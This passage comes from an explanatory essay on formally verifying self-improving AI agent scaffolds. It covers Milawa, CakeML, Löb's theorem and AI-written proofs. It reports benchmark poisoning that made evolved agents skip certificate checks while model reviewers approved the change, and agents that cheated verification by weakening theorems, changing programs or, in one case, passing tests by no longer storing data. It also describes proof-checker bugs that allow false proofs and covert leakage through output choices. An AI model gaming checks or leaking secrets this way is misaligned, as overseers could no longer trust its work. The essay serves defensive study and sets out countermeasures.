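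Unlike Thompson's backdoor, though, the contamination is visible in the source. A person who read SICA's evolved instructions could find the passage about disabling certificate checks. In this respect, source review works better for scaffolds than one would expect from Thompson's lecture.

Review by language models didn't work as well. In SICA, a committee of three model reviewers examines each proposed change. In the Qwen3.5 runs, all three endorsed skipping the check everywhere. In the Sonnet 4.5 run, the part of the agent that proposes changes flagged the behaviour as a "security anti-pattern" and suggested a fix, but the committee asked only for simpler wording, and the instruction stayed in. When Roesner and Kohno added a reviewer with orders to veto insecure changes, it approved the first one, on the grounds that it applied only to test environments, and blocked the next. Because the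 system weighs a reviewer's advice against the benchmark score, they suggest a veto that it must obey whatever the score.

### Harm that stays inside the sandbox

Suppose the company from the running example evolves its agent on a poisoned benchmark, then asks the agent to write a program that downloads invoices from a supplier. The agent reads only files under `/work`, writes the program there and stops. A month later, the program runs on an accounting server, and someone on the network sends it false invoices with a new bank account number.

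The agent has broken no rule, because the company's policy allows it to write files in its workspace. The contaminated version would pass a correct proof of the workspace rule, the spending limit and every network rule, and PocketFlow's theorem would still hold. The harm happens when somebody else runs the program, outside the agent runs that the proof describes.

To catch it, the company would need a rule about the content of what the agent writes:

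for every program q that the agent delivers, and every HTTPS connection that q opens: q checks the server's certificate

By Rice's theorem, no checker can decide this correctly for every program. The company could instead enforce a stricter rule, as Haven does for tools, and allow connections only through an approved function that always performs the check. A checker outside the agent's reach would examine every program before delivery and reject any that opens a connection in another way or could generate new code while running. Even if the scaffold remained contaminated, it could not get an insecure connection past the checker.

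Before the attack, however, nobody would have had much reason to write this rule. Python's standard web functions check certificates by default, and the unevolved agents never skipped the check in Roesner and Kohno's tests of incidental connections, so a list of the agent's known faults wouldn't have included skipping it. The general security benchmark in their study, which specialists designed to test for insecure code, also had no task about certificates until Roesner and Kohno added one.

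The rule would also cover only one flaw. An attacker who knew about it could target digital signatures instead, as Roesner and Kohno did in their second example, and the company would need another rule. Some rules also need exceptions. For example, skipping the certificate check can be reasonable for a server inside the company's own network.

The company can use existing security scanners, which look for many known flaws in source code, instead of thinking of every rule itself. Roesner and Kohno expect these scanners to find this flaw easily. Running one on everything the agent writes would be sensible and take little effort, but an attacker can run the same scanner and choose a flaw that it misses.

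A fixed kernel like the Infinity Machine's wouldn't help if the poisoned benchmark were inside it, because the kernel would protect bad tasks from change as strictly as good ones. The benchmark therefore belongs in the trusted base, and the company should check where it came from before the first generation runs. Roesner and Kohno also suggest adding an internal benchmark that rewards secure behaviour alongside any external ones. Wheeler's idea could be adapted by using a second benchmark from an unrelated source in place of a second compiler. The company could evolve two copies of the agent, one on each benchmark, give both the same neutral tasks and investigate any consistent difference in the code they write. In the experiment with Hyperagents, this comparison would have shown 30 insecure solutions on one side and none on the other.

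## Milawa: a proof checker that verified its own replacements

Every guarantee described so far depends on a proof checker that the agent must not be able to edit. If that checker is slow, it stays slow, like the Infinity Machine's fixed kernel. Milawa, a program for finding and checking mathematical proofs, can replace its own checker safely. Jared Davis built it for a doctoral dissertation, *A self-verifying theorem prover* (2009). Milawa starts with an 800-line checker that accepts only the most basic steps of logic. After ten replacements, its checker accepts long chains of automatic reasoning as a single step.

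### The theorem behind each replacement

The first checker, Level 1, reads a proof as a tree of steps. Each step contains its conclusion, the rule it uses and the earlier steps it relies on. The checker has a short function for each rule. According to the project's web page, *Milawa*, the checker is short enough for people to verify by reading and discussing it, as mathematicians do with ordinary proofs.

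A command called `switch` installs a new checker. Before using it, the user must prove a theorem about the new checker, and the checker currently installed must accept the proof. Davis and Myreen (2015), in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, call this theorem the fidelity claim:

for every x: the new checker accepts x ⟹ there is a p such that Level 1 accepts p, and p has the same conclusion as x

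If everything Level 1 accepts is true, then the fidelity claim it accepted for Level 2 is true. Anything Level 2 accepts therefore has a Level 1 proof, so it is true as well. Level 2 can then check the claim for Level 3, and so on up to Level 11. Each claim refers to Level 1 rather than to the previous level, so small losses can't build up.

A new checker can satisfy the claim without being useful. Davis and Myreen point out that a checker that rejected every proof would be safe to install.

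One of Level 2's 26 new rules shows how a fidelity proof works. The rule turns "A or B" into "B or A" in one step. Level 1 has no such rule, but it has these two:

- For any A, conclude ¬A ∨ A.
- From A ∨ B and ¬A ∨ C, conclude B ∨ C.

Substituting A for C in the second rule gives B ∨ A, so a short function can expand every use of the new rule into Level 1 steps. Davis proved that this function always outputs a well-formed proof that has the right conclusion and passes Level 1. With a function like this for each new rule, the fidelity claim follows by induction on the steps of a proof. Milawa never has to run these functions when it uses Level 2, because it is enough to have proved that they would work.

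The company from the running example could let its agent improve the checker in the same way. Suppose the agent proposes a shortcut that treats any function as obeying the workspace rule if it resolves a path, tests the resolved path and then opens it. Each use expands into the short proof for version 1 of `read_file`, so the agent can prove fidelity. If the shortcut left out the resolving step, the new checker would accept version 2. No basic proof shows that version 2 is safe, so the fidelity claim would be false and a sound checker would reject the switch.

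The fidelity claim is about a function in Milawa's logic, but the computer runs a Lisp function. Milawa therefore creates both from the same definition and doesn't let users redefine the functions its checker depends on. Without these safeguards, an agent could prove that a harmless definition is faithful and then run different code.

### Finding the proofs and checking them

Davis used the finished but not yet trusted Level 11 prover to find the fidelity proofs for all the levels. A program then translated each proof into a form that the level below could check. Proof-carrying code similarly separates finding a proof from checking it.

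The levels exist because proofs that use only basic steps are too long. Davis and Myreen used Milawa to generate the same proof, about the part that evaluates expressions, for different levels.

| Level | Time to write the proof | Size in millions of list cells | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 104 minutes | 8,289 | 524 minutes |
| 3 | 48 minutes | 4,310 | 89 minutes |
| 6 | 25 minutes | 426 | 46 minutes |
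| 9 | 3 minutes | 129 | 7 minutes |
| 11 | 8 seconds | 27 | 3 minutes |

At Level 1, the attempt at this proof failed after Milawa had used more than 25 gigabytes of memory. Early in the project, Davis had worried that even the first switch would be infeasible. The fidelity proof for Level 2 took 421 definitions, 4,188 theorems and 1.7 gigabytes, but about 80% of the definitions and theorems were general groundwork that later levels could reuse.

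Published figures for the whole system differ, mostly because they count different things. Davis and Myreen give 2,081 definitions, 13,563 theorems and 8.4 gigabytes of proof files for all ten replacements. Davis's thesis defence slides, *A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover* (2009), give 2,700 definitions and 11,600 theorems, but these figures are for a preliminary plan of the proof in ACL2, an established theorem prover that Milawa imitates. The slides round the proof files to 9 gigabytes. A later version stored repeated passages only once and fitted everything into a single 4-gigabyte file.

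Published line counts for the core program also differ. Myreen and Davis (2011), in *A Verified Runtime for a Verified Theorem Prover*, give 2,000 lines, including the 800-line checker. *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, an earlier paper with the same title as the 2015 one, gives the same figure. The 2015 paper gives 1,700. It leaves out 300 lines needed only to run Milawa on an ordinary Lisp system, which probably explains the difference. The prover that this core verified has about 100,000 lines.

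Checking all the proofs took 13.8 hours on Davis's home computer, 19.8 hours on a MacBook and 31.2 hours on a server. That is a long time for one upgrade, but the checking is done only once, and every later proof benefits. Such an upgrade would do little for a company whose agent submits short proofs about file access. It would be more useful for a scaffold with dozens of kinds of action, where proofs could become long enough to slow the whole search.

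### Soundness down to the machine code

The chain of fidelity claims leaves open whether Level 1 itself accepts only true statements. Davis and Myreen answered this with HOL4, a separate theorem prover based on higher-order logic. They proved three things:

- Milawa's rules of inference lead only to true statements.
- The 1,700 lines of Lisp follow those rules.
- The Lisp system that runs them executes them correctly.

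Other projects had usually assumed that the underlying Lisp system was correct, because ordinary Lisp systems are far larger than the checkers that run on them. Magnus Myreen therefore built Jitawa, a new Lisp system with 8,200 verified machine instructions. It compiles new functions to machine code while it runs, which Milawa needs each time it installs a checker. Running all ten replacements on Jitawa took five days, about eight times as long as on a fast unverified Lisp system.

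The combined theorem is that whatever commands Milawa receives, including `switch` commands, it either stops with an error message or prints only true theorems. A program that always stopped with an error would also satisfy this theorem, but Milawa completed all ten replacements without an error.

The project found no way to prove a false statement, but it exposed two minor bugs in the core program. One was a missing entry in a table of functions. The other allowed a definition with a badly formed list of parameters. Both bugs appear in the printed text of Davis's dissertation, where many careful readers had missed them. This is a reason to be cautious about small checkers that people have checked only by reading.

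Davis and Myreen say a sceptic could still doubt HOL4 and the software that runs it, the operating system, the hardware, their description of the processor, and their definition of what makes a formula true. They estimate that Milawa and Jitawa took about four person-years. Milawa's simple logic made this possible, and they expected the same work to be considerably harder for a mainstream prover.

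### The Gödel machine

Milawa requires only that a new checker be faithful. The Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, requires a proof that the rewrite is useful. It has two parts that take turns running. One works on the machine's tasks, and the other searches for proofs. The machine's axioms describe its hardware, its own initial code, its environment and the rewards it can earn. If u is the total reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life, it runs a rewriting program r only after proving

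u(run r now) > u(continue searching)

The program r may change anything, including the proof search and the rule for accepting rewrites. The right side of the inequality already includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later. A machine that switches has therefore proved that waiting would be worse, so if the axioms are true, it won't adopt a rewrite it should have passed over.

Practical agents can't produce such proofs, because nobody can write axioms that predict how well a language model will use a new tool. The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on benchmark scores for this reason. Even with good axioms, searching for a proof could take longer than the rewrite saves, and by Gödel's incompleteness theorem some useful rewrites may have no proof.

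A further difficulty would remain even if the machine knew everything about its environment. The rewritten machine will make its own rewrites, each justified by a proof that the present machine hasn't seen. To show that those rewrites will be good, the present machine has to reason that whatever its successor proves is true.

### Löb's theorem

Martin Löb showed in 1955 that a formal system can hardly ever draw this conclusion about its own proofs. Let T be a consistent system that includes ordinary arithmetic, and write □φ for the statement "T proves φ". Löb's theorem states:

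if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ

T can therefore show "if I can prove φ, then φ is true" only when it can prove φ anyway.

The proof uses three facts about provability. If T proves a statement, T also proves that it proves that statement. T proves this general fact about itself. T also proves that if it proves both "A implies B" and A, then it proves B.

Now suppose that T proves □φ → φ. Let L be a sentence that amounts to "if T proves this sentence, then φ", so that T proves

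L ↔ (□L → φ)

Such a sentence exists for the same reason that Thompson's compiler can contain a description of its own text. T can then reason as follows:

| Step | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □L → □(□L → φ) | L implies □L → φ, and T can prove that |
| 2 | □L → (□□L → □φ) | Step 1, and T's knowledge about implications |
| 3 | □L → □□L | If T proves L, it proves that it does |
| 4 | □L → □φ | Steps 2 and 3 |
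| 5 | □L → φ | Step 4 and the assumption □φ → φ |
| 6 | L | Step 5 is what L states |
| 7 | □L | T has just proved L |
| 8 | φ | Steps 5 and 7 |

If φ is the false statement 0 = 1, then □φ → φ means that T never proves 0 = 1, i.e. that T is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if T proved this, it would also prove 0 = 1. This special case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

A stronger system can still prove a weaker one sound, as HOL4 did for Milawa. Davis and Myreen describe similar results by John Harrison about another prover, HOL Light. Harrison added an axiom to HOL Light's logic and used the stronger logic to prove the original consistent. He also used the original logic to prove that a version with one axiom removed is consistent.

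### The obstacle for an agent that builds its successor

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied the theorem to self-modification in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Their agent takes an action only after proving in T that the action is safe. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule but perhaps finds proofs faster. By examining the successor's code, the agent can establish, for every action b,

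the successor does b ⟹ □Safe(b)

It needs to conclude

the successor does b ⟹ Safe(b)

The missing step is □Safe(b) → Safe(b). By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for actions it already proves safe. If T proved it for every action, it would also prove that reading the payroll file is safe.

The agent can't approve a successor in general, even if the successor's rule for acting is exactly its own. It could avoid this problem by working out in advance everything the successor will do and proving each action safe itself, but then it would have to do all the successor's thinking, and a faster successor would be pointless.

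One response is to give each successor a weaker system than its parent's. Suppose T₀ is a basic system, T₁ adds the assumption that T₀'s proofs are correct, T₂ adds the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉. After ten generations, the agents reach T₀ and can't approve another successor. Starting with an infinite sequence of these systems doesn't help, because the first successor has to use one of them, and only finitely many are below it.

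Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around this. In one, the system has a symbol κ for a whole number whose value it can't determine, and an axiom that allows an agent to trust a proof as long as κ is above zero. Each act of trust lowers the count by one:

κ > 0 → (□φ → φ with κ − 1 in place of κ)

The axiom is consistent because it requires nothing when κ is zero. One can show from outside the system that it is also true for any larger κ, so the agents never have to run out of trust. But it's unclear what κ would mean to a real agent, or why an agent should believe an axiom about it. The construction shows that a long line of equally strong agents is possible in principle, but it is hard to see how to use it to build one.

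### Reflection in higher-order logic and later attempts

Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar made part of this work usable in a real theorem prover. *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (2015) adds a principle of the form "if φ is provable, then φ" to HOL4. Their method assumes a large cardinal, a set big enough to contain a complete model of higher-order logic. Every statement provable in the logic is true in that model. For each φ, their program also produces a proof that φ means the same inside the model as outside it, so φ holds whenever it is provable.

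This doesn't contradict Löb's theorem, because the proofs the system trusts are not allowed to use the large cardinal. The trusting system is again stronger than the trusted one. Fallenstein and Kumar used an infinite series of large cardinals to extend the method to a version of the κ construction, which is meant for systems that replace themselves. The paper provides the logical tool but doesn't include a working agent that uses it.

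Dan Willard took another approach, developing systems of arithmetic that can prove their own consistency. They are too weak for Löb's theorem to apply. For example, they can't prove that any two numbers have a product. A scaffold whose spending limit depends on multiplying a price by a quantity would already be hard to verify in such a system.

Another idea is to give up certainty. *Understanding Trust* (2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but says he didn't show that such agents would approve successors like themselves. The paper sketches some results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility. These are results in decision theory, still far from a guarantee about a program's code.

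### One formal system for every version

Adam Chlipala, a computer scientist who hopes to base safe self-improvement on verified compilers, offers a simpler answer. The developers choose one formal system at the start, with its formulas, rules of proof and procedure for checking proofs. Every program that the self-improving system creates must come with a proof in that formal system, or at least a proof that such a proof exists. Nobody needs to adopt a new formal system or prove the old one consistent.

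This avoids Löb's theorem because no version has to prove that its successor's proofs will be true. When version 1 writes version 2, the checker receives a proof about version 2 itself, and it receives a new proof about version 3 when version 2 writes that. The developers have to believe that the system's theorems are true, but that belief stays outside the system, as it already does when engineers rely on Lean or HOL4.

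Milawa follows this pattern. The two claims it could try to prove about a new checker look similar:

- **Fidelity:** the new checker accepts a proof of φ ⟹ Level 1 has a proof of φ
- **Truth:** the new checker accepts a proof of φ ⟹ φ

Löb's theorem prevents Milawa from proving the truth claim unless Milawa is inconsistent. Each new checker also accepts every Level 1 proof, so the truth claim would include □φ → φ for every φ, and Milawa could then prove anything. The fidelity claim establishes only that the new checker proves nothing that Level 1 can't. Whoever decided to trust Level 1 still has to judge whether what it proves is true.

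Chlipala's alternative, a proof that a proof exists, requires developers to trust slightly more than the system's consistency. A consistent system can still prove that a proof exists when there is none, so developers must also believe what it proves about the existence of proofs. For a well-studied system this is a very small extra assumption, and anyone who accepts Milawa's Level 11 has already made it.

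### When the obstacle still applies

An acceptance test that demands a proof about each successor can preserve the workspace rule through every later version, but version 0 can't carry out the induction that shows this. Let Good(v) mean that version v obeys the rule and keeps the same acceptance test. The induction needs

for every v: □Good(v) → Good(v)

If T proved this, Löb's theorem would apply to each v separately, and T would prove that every scaffold is good, including the one with version 2 of `read_file`.

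The company can carry out the induction by adding that one line to T as an axiom. It can then prove in the stronger system that all later versions are good. This creates no descending tower, because the agents keep using T and only the company uses the stronger system. The obstacle matters only if an agent must supply this argument itself, for example because the policy makes it responsible for everything its successors will ever do and no outside checker examines them.

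The obstacle also applies when an agent tries to adopt stronger axioms. If its new system proves a statement that the old one can't, the fidelity claim is false, and a sound checker will never accept it. So Milawa can shorten its proofs but not strengthen its logic. This restriction matters little for access limits, since their proofs need few axioms and a person can add another when necessary.

An agent like the Gödel machine would still meet the obstacle, because the usefulness of a rewrite depends on how good the successor's later decisions are. Developers don't need to solve this problem if they accept benchmark scores as evidence of usefulness and require proofs only about limits.

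### Bugs in real checkers

Even when the formal system is fixed, the program that checks its proofs can contain mistakes. In July 2026, for example, Lean accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. Lean's release note for version 4.32.2 (2026) traces the error to the kernel, which dropped some unused arguments without checking them when it processed certain type definitions. An attacker could exploit this to prove any statement, even if the user checked the proof with Comparator.

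A common remedy is to run a second checker written by a different programmer, much as Wheeler tested one compiler with another. The independent checker nanoda didn't have this bug. But skybrian quotes the developers as finding that the original Collatz file also passed a week-old version of nanoda, which had an unrelated bug. The official kernel ignored one part of the file, so that part could contain whatever was needed to exploit nanoda's bug.

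Independent checkers are therefore better protection against accidents than against an attacker. If two checkers each mishandle one honest proof in a million, and their faults are unrelated, both will rarely fail on the same proof. But an attacker can try to put exploits for both checkers into one file. A second checker still makes the attack harder, because the attacker needs a bug in each checker and a way to combine them. Another of Lean's release notes mentions kernel bugs that affect Comparator unless the user also runs an external checker.

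In *Riemann con leche*, Lean developer Breitner (2026) attributes a short spike in such discoveries in 2026 to AI models, which had become very good at finding bugs. The spike affected Lean's kernel, other checkers for Lean and other proof assistants. Breitner hasn't seen an agent exploit a checker bug unless someone asked it to. That is reassuring about ordinary use, but less so about self-modification. A self-improving system keeps whatever passes its tests, so one accidental exploit could survive and spread to later versions.

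### Verified checkers

A simpler checker leaves less room for bugs. Carneiro's *Metamath Zero* describes a system with a deliberately simple logic and a proof format that a program can check in time roughly proportional to the proof's length. Lean's logic is more complicated, and its developers have encouraged people to write many checkers for it. Breitner counts 36 in a public collection, but argues that the real solution is a checker proven never to accept a false statement.

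Breitner's first attempt verified individual results instead. Starting from nanoda, Breitner had Claude write a checker that proved each of its steps correct in a small proof system for set theory. For example, if it simplified one expression to another, it also proved that both stood for the same set. This resembles translation validation, since it guarantees each accepted proof without guaranteeing the checker. After a few weeks, the checker could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. But the extra proofs made it too slow for practical use, and Breitner turned to con-leche, a checker verified once for all proofs.

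Con-leche soon faced a demanding test when Levent Alpöge released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, in November 2026. The proof was 17 million lines long, too long for anyone to check by reading. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same raw proof file. Two tools then confirmed that its final theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, which experts had already examined.

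Lean's official kernel, the verified checkers con-leche and con-ron, and several other checkers written in different programming languages all accepted the proof. They worked from an export that contained only proof data, so no program hidden in Alpöge's files could interfere. A company could do the same with an agent's proofs by keeping its own copy of the theorem statement, accepting the proof only as data, and running at least one verified checker alongside the official one.

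The proofs about con-leche and con-ron assume that set theory is sound. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable because, by Löb's theorem, Lean can't prove that all its own theorems are true. Set theory is a reasonable choice because mathematicians have relied on it for about a century, and far more people have examined it than have examined any one checker.

Checkers also keep changing. Lean fixed one kernel bug on 22 July 2026 and the Collatz bug on 28 July, so an agent's proof that passed on 21 July was checked by a version with both bugs. After each fix, a company should recheck the proof of its current scaffold. This needn't take long. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that nanoda checked the entire proof, exported from 175,187 Lean modules, in under 28 minutes.

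## Self-compiling compilers and proofs written by AI

Milawa replaced its own proof checker ten times without losing its guarantee. Many compilers can also produce their own replacements, because they are written in the language they translate. CakeML is one of them, and its correctness proof covers the compiler's own machine code.

### How CakeML compiles itself

CakeML translates programs in a language of the ML family, which programmers use for many theorem provers. Kumar, Myreen and colleagues (2014), in *CakeML*, describe how they built the compiler inside HOL4, the theorem prover behind Milawa's soundness proof. They first defined it as a mathematical function C from program texts to lists of instructions. They then proved that, for every program p that passes the type checker,

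C(p) behaves like p

In other words, the compiled program prints only what the language's definition allows and runs forever only if p does. It may also stop with an out-of-memory error.

At this point C is only a definition in logic. The obvious next step would be to translate it with an existing compiler, but a compiler poisoned in Thompson's way could then corrupt the result. Kumar and colleagues avoid this in three steps:

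1. A tool translates the definition of C into an ordinary CakeML program s and proves that s computes C.
2. HOL4 calculates C(s) by applying the definition of C step by step. It records the result as a theorem, C(s) = b, where b is a list of simple instructions.
3. The correctness theorem applies to s as it does to any other program, so b behaves like s. Since s computes C, b does too.

A second verified translation turns b into machine code. The only other compiler involved is the one that built HOL4, and it could do harm only by making HOL4 accept a false theorem. The trusted base also includes a formal description of the processor and a 30-line C program that allocates memory and handles input and output.

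The first version was slow. Compared with interpreted OCaml, a related language, it was 2.2 times as fast on one small benchmark but took about twice as long on three others. Compiled OCaml was two to eight times as fast as interpreted OCaml on all four.

### Why every later generation is correct

Suppose a developer uses the finished compiler K₀ to compile its own source s, then uses the result to compile s again, and so on:

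Kₙ₊₁ = Kₙ(s)

K₀ is correct by the proof above. If Kₙ is correct, then Kₙ₊₁ behaves like s, and s is a correct compiler, so Kₙ₊₁ is correct. By induction, every generation is correct, so nobody has to write a new proof for each one.

Self-compilation alone does not improve a compiler. K₀ computes C and is itself the result of applying C to s, so K₁ and every later generation are the same program as K₀. To get a better compiler, someone has to change the source to s′ and prove that s′ is also correct. A self-modifying agent would likewise need a new proof each time it changed its source. A verified compiler would only guarantee that the translation is correct, a step left unproved in PocketFlow and SEVerA.

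### Compiling new code in a running program

Some agents write a new tool and use it in the same session. *Cakes That Bake Cakes* (Sewell, Myreen and colleagues, 2023) extends CakeML's guarantee to programs that do this, using a new operation called `Eval`. The running program passes the new source code to its own copy of the compiler. `Eval` then writes the machine code into memory just after the existing code and runs it. Old and new functions can call each other.

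The proof was hard to extend because the compiler has more than 30 passes and eight intermediate languages, and a block of raw bytes has no obvious meaning in most of them. Sewell and colleagues solved this by adding an imaginary list of all the programs the run will load. When new bytes arrive, the language's definition takes the next program from the list and checks that it compiles to exactly those bytes, which then have the same meaning as the program. The list exists only in the proof, so it adds no running time.

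New code also broke proofs that assumed the whole program was known in advance. The compiler normally deletes functions that nothing calls, but later code might call them, so the team switched this optimisation off for programs that use `Eval`. Another optimisation assumed that a given variable is set in only one place, so the team had to prove that new code never sets a variable from earlier code.

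A scaffold would have the same problem. "No tool calls `open` directly" might be true of all the code present at startup but become false once the agent loads another tool. The acceptance test therefore has to run whenever code enters the scaffold, not just when a new version starts.

CakeML's interactive prompt runs the type checker on each new piece of code before compiling it, because no earlier check can cover code that doesn't exist yet. A company could run a proof checker at the same point. A correct compiler alone wouldn't protect the company, because it would translate version 2 of `read_file` exactly as written, and the program would still read `/etc/passwd`.

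Type checking can enforce some limits by itself. Candle, a theorem prover built with `Eval`, represents proved theorems as values of a type called `thm`. Only the functions in its small kernel can create these values, so users can add any code they like but can't forge a theorem. A scaffold could treat approvals the same way. Only the function that asks a person for approval could create an `ApprovedDraft`, and the email function would accept nothing else. The agent could then rewrite all the code between these two functions without supplying a proof, as long as it had no other route to the mail server.

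The extension is fast enough for practical use. Candle loads its standard theory in 98 seconds, using `Eval` 4,356 times, while the unverified prover HOL Light loads its version in 75 seconds. However, the proof assumes that the program correctly reads the compiler's saved state from a file, so an agent that could write to that file could undermine the guarantee.

### Chlipala's challenge and its two warnings

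In *Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers*, Adam Chlipala proposes verified compilers as a test case for safe self-improvement. The challenge is to build a compiler that compiles itself, uses large-scale parallel computing to search for better code, and has a proof of everything that turns out to matter. Later generations could improve because a faster compiler can examine more possibilities in the same search time and may find better code, including for itself.

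Chlipala chose compilers because they are useful, they have been used for decades to build their own successors, and people agree on what a correct compiler does. No existing verified compiler meets the challenge. CompCert can't even compile itself, because it compiles C but is written in the language of the theorem prover Rocq.

Chlipala first warns that any freedom left in a specification can be used to leak secrets. Suppose an email server may list an employee's messages in any order, so that it can use whichever order is fastest. The server could choose the order according to what is in the boss's inbox. Ten messages can appear in 10! = 3,628,800 orders, which is enough to encode any six-digit number. Similarly, a compiler that serves many customers may choose among many correct translations of a program, and its choice could encode another customer's source code.

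A refinement proof like PocketFlow's wouldn't detect this, because every order is allowed. The workspace rule isn't affected, since a read outside `/work` is forbidden whatever else the scaffold chooses. But a company that wants its agent to keep secrets has to restrict the agent's harmless-looking choices too.

The second warning is that even if the server always gives the same list, the time it takes may depend on the boss's inbox. Even if the total time is constant, when the server writes to memory may still vary with the inbox, and a spy whose program runs on the same cloud machine could observe this. A proof rules out such leaks only if its description of the machine includes time and memory access.

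Chlipala suggests one remedy for both problems. The specification lists several fully determined behaviours, each safe, and the system picks one without reading any secrets. Its choice can surprise its owners, but its behaviour afterwards can't. This still leaves a compiler plenty of room for new optimisations. The approach would suit individual tools in a scaffold, but hardly the language model, because nobody can list its behaviour in advance.

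### What a scaffold lacks

The source program given to a compiler determines what the output must do, so one definition of correctness covers every program. A scaffold has no such standard, and its previous version can't serve as one because an improved scaffold should behave differently. Someone has to specify what the company wants from the agent, and "read only files under `/work`" is far easier to specify than "do good work on the project".

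Even a compiler's correctness is obvious only if its source language has an exact definition. The investment firm Paradigm set out to verify a compiler for Solidity, the most popular language for programs that run on blockchains. Paradigm's *Formally Verifying a Compiler Using Automated Research* explains that Solidity had no formal definition. The firm wrote one, which it expects to contain mistakes, and set up a contest to find them. Contestants score points for programs that behave differently under the definition and the existing compiler.

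The company in the running example could hold a similar contest for its axioms about files and links, because it could settle every dispute by running a test on a real Linux machine. It couldn't do this for the policy itself, because if the policy allows the agent to read a file of passwords that somebody left in `/work`, no test on a machine can show whether that was intended.

### Proofs of millions of lines

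Benchmarks such as VERINA and DafnyBench consist mostly of short programs, so work on complete systems now gives a better idea of how well models write proofs.

Under Chlipala's post, a reader linked to a case study by the research organisation Basis on a smaller version of the verified-compiler challenge. Even this version seemed beyond the models of the time. Chlipala replied that even if a model succeeded, several days would be too long to spend on such a compiler.

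AI models have since written several compiler correctness proofs. Rinard (2026), in *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler*, had Claude Code write a compiler and its complete correctness proof in Lean. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how coding agents ported CompCert to Lean in six weeks. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 7,800-line proof for another verified compiler in about 96 hours. A comparable proof written by hand had taken several months.

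Paradigm's agents, mainly GPT-5.6, finished and verified the second half of the Solidity compiler, which turns an intermediate language into blockchain instructions. This took about 1,700 hours and cost about $150,000. Nobody at the firm read or wrote any of the code, but staff helped choose the theorem. The agents spent days trying to prove that the source and compiled programs agree in every possible state of the outside world. Staff then suggested a stronger claim that was easier to prove, that the programs agree however the outside world works, provided the same call gets the same answer. Moon and Varshney's proof about PocketFlow is similarly easier because it assumes nothing about the model.

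Larger projects followed in the autumn of 2026. *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's agents wrote over three million lines of Lean to verify the core cryptography of the messaging app Signal, down to its machine instructions. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) describes a project by Anthropic and the company Theorem that proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, with an average of nearly 1.5 million lines of proof per library. Like the Signal proof, these proofs cover the compiled code, so a compiler bug can't invalidate them.

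Being able to update proofs as code changes matters even more for a self-modifying agent. According to slides from a June 2026 talk by Lean's developers, engineers keep adding processor-specific optimisations to SymCrypt, Microsoft's main cryptographic library, and the proofs are updated to match the new code. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026), agents made the changes themselves. They sped up programs by reordering calculations or removing intermediate steps, and proved each new version correct. These rewrites preserve behaviour, so they are easier to specify than a new tool, but many of an agent's edits to its scaffold could be of this kind.

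### A short theorem and a long specification

Claude and Alpöge's Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis has 17 million lines. Earlier in 2026, Claude wrote another proof of about 13 million lines, which according to Anthropic contains 29,511 theorems. Proving an access rule for a scaffold like PocketFlow takes a tiny fraction of this, so the amount of proof that has to be written no longer limits verification.

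The specification is a different matter. The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function ζ, and it fits on one line:

ζ(s) = 0 and s is not −2, −4, −6, … ⟹ the real part of s is ½

To know what Alpöge and Claude proved, a mathematician has to understand this line and the definitions it uses, but doesn't have to read the 17 million lines. Those definitions come from Lean's library Mathlib, and people have derived many well-known results from them, so someone would probably have noticed a serious mistake.

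A specification for a scaffold has to define files, links, processes, network connections and approvals, and few people will use those definitions for anything else. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that a cryptographic protocol can require someone to check a thousand lines of Lean by hand, though this was still much easier than checking the arguments in the protocol's original paper. Claude sped up the review by preparing a document that showed the Lean statements beside that paper's English ones. A company could show Lean statements beside its written policy in the same way, as long as the agent whose scaffold is under review doesn't write the English side.

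The definitions in a scaffold's specification can also be wrong in a way that Mathlib's can't. The zeta function has exactly the properties that follow from its definition, but Linux may not handle a link the way the company's axiom describes. A scaffold's specification also needs a new part whenever the agent adds a tool with a new kind of effect, while the statement of the Riemann hypothesis hasn't changed since 1859. Mistakes are more serious for a scaffold too, because a wrong definition may let the agent read the payroll file, whereas in mathematics it only makes the theorem less interesting.

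### Getting past the verifier

*Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data. The new version passed all the tests. Requiring a proof that every successful write survives a restart would have ruled that version out, but only if the agent couldn't change the statement it had to prove.

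Agents change the program or the statement when they can. SEVerA's agent sometimes did this on DafnyBench when nothing required it to leave the programs intact. Paradigm had to revise its specification during the project because nobody knew at first exactly which theorem was achievable. It found that leaving these revisions to agents tended to lead to drift or cheating, so people decided which ones to allow.

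Most ways of cheating have a simple countermeasure:

| What the agent changes | Why verification succeeds | What prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| The theorem | The new statement is easier | Comparing it with the company's own copy |
| A definition used in the theorem | The text is the same but means something else | Comparing the definitions too |
| The list of axioms | The proof assumes what it should prove | Allowing only approved axioms |
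| The program | The proof is about different code | Installing only the code named in the theorem |
| The checker's behaviour, through a bug | The checker accepts an invalid proof | Checking the proof data with several checkers |

None of these helps if the company's own copy of the theorem is too weak.

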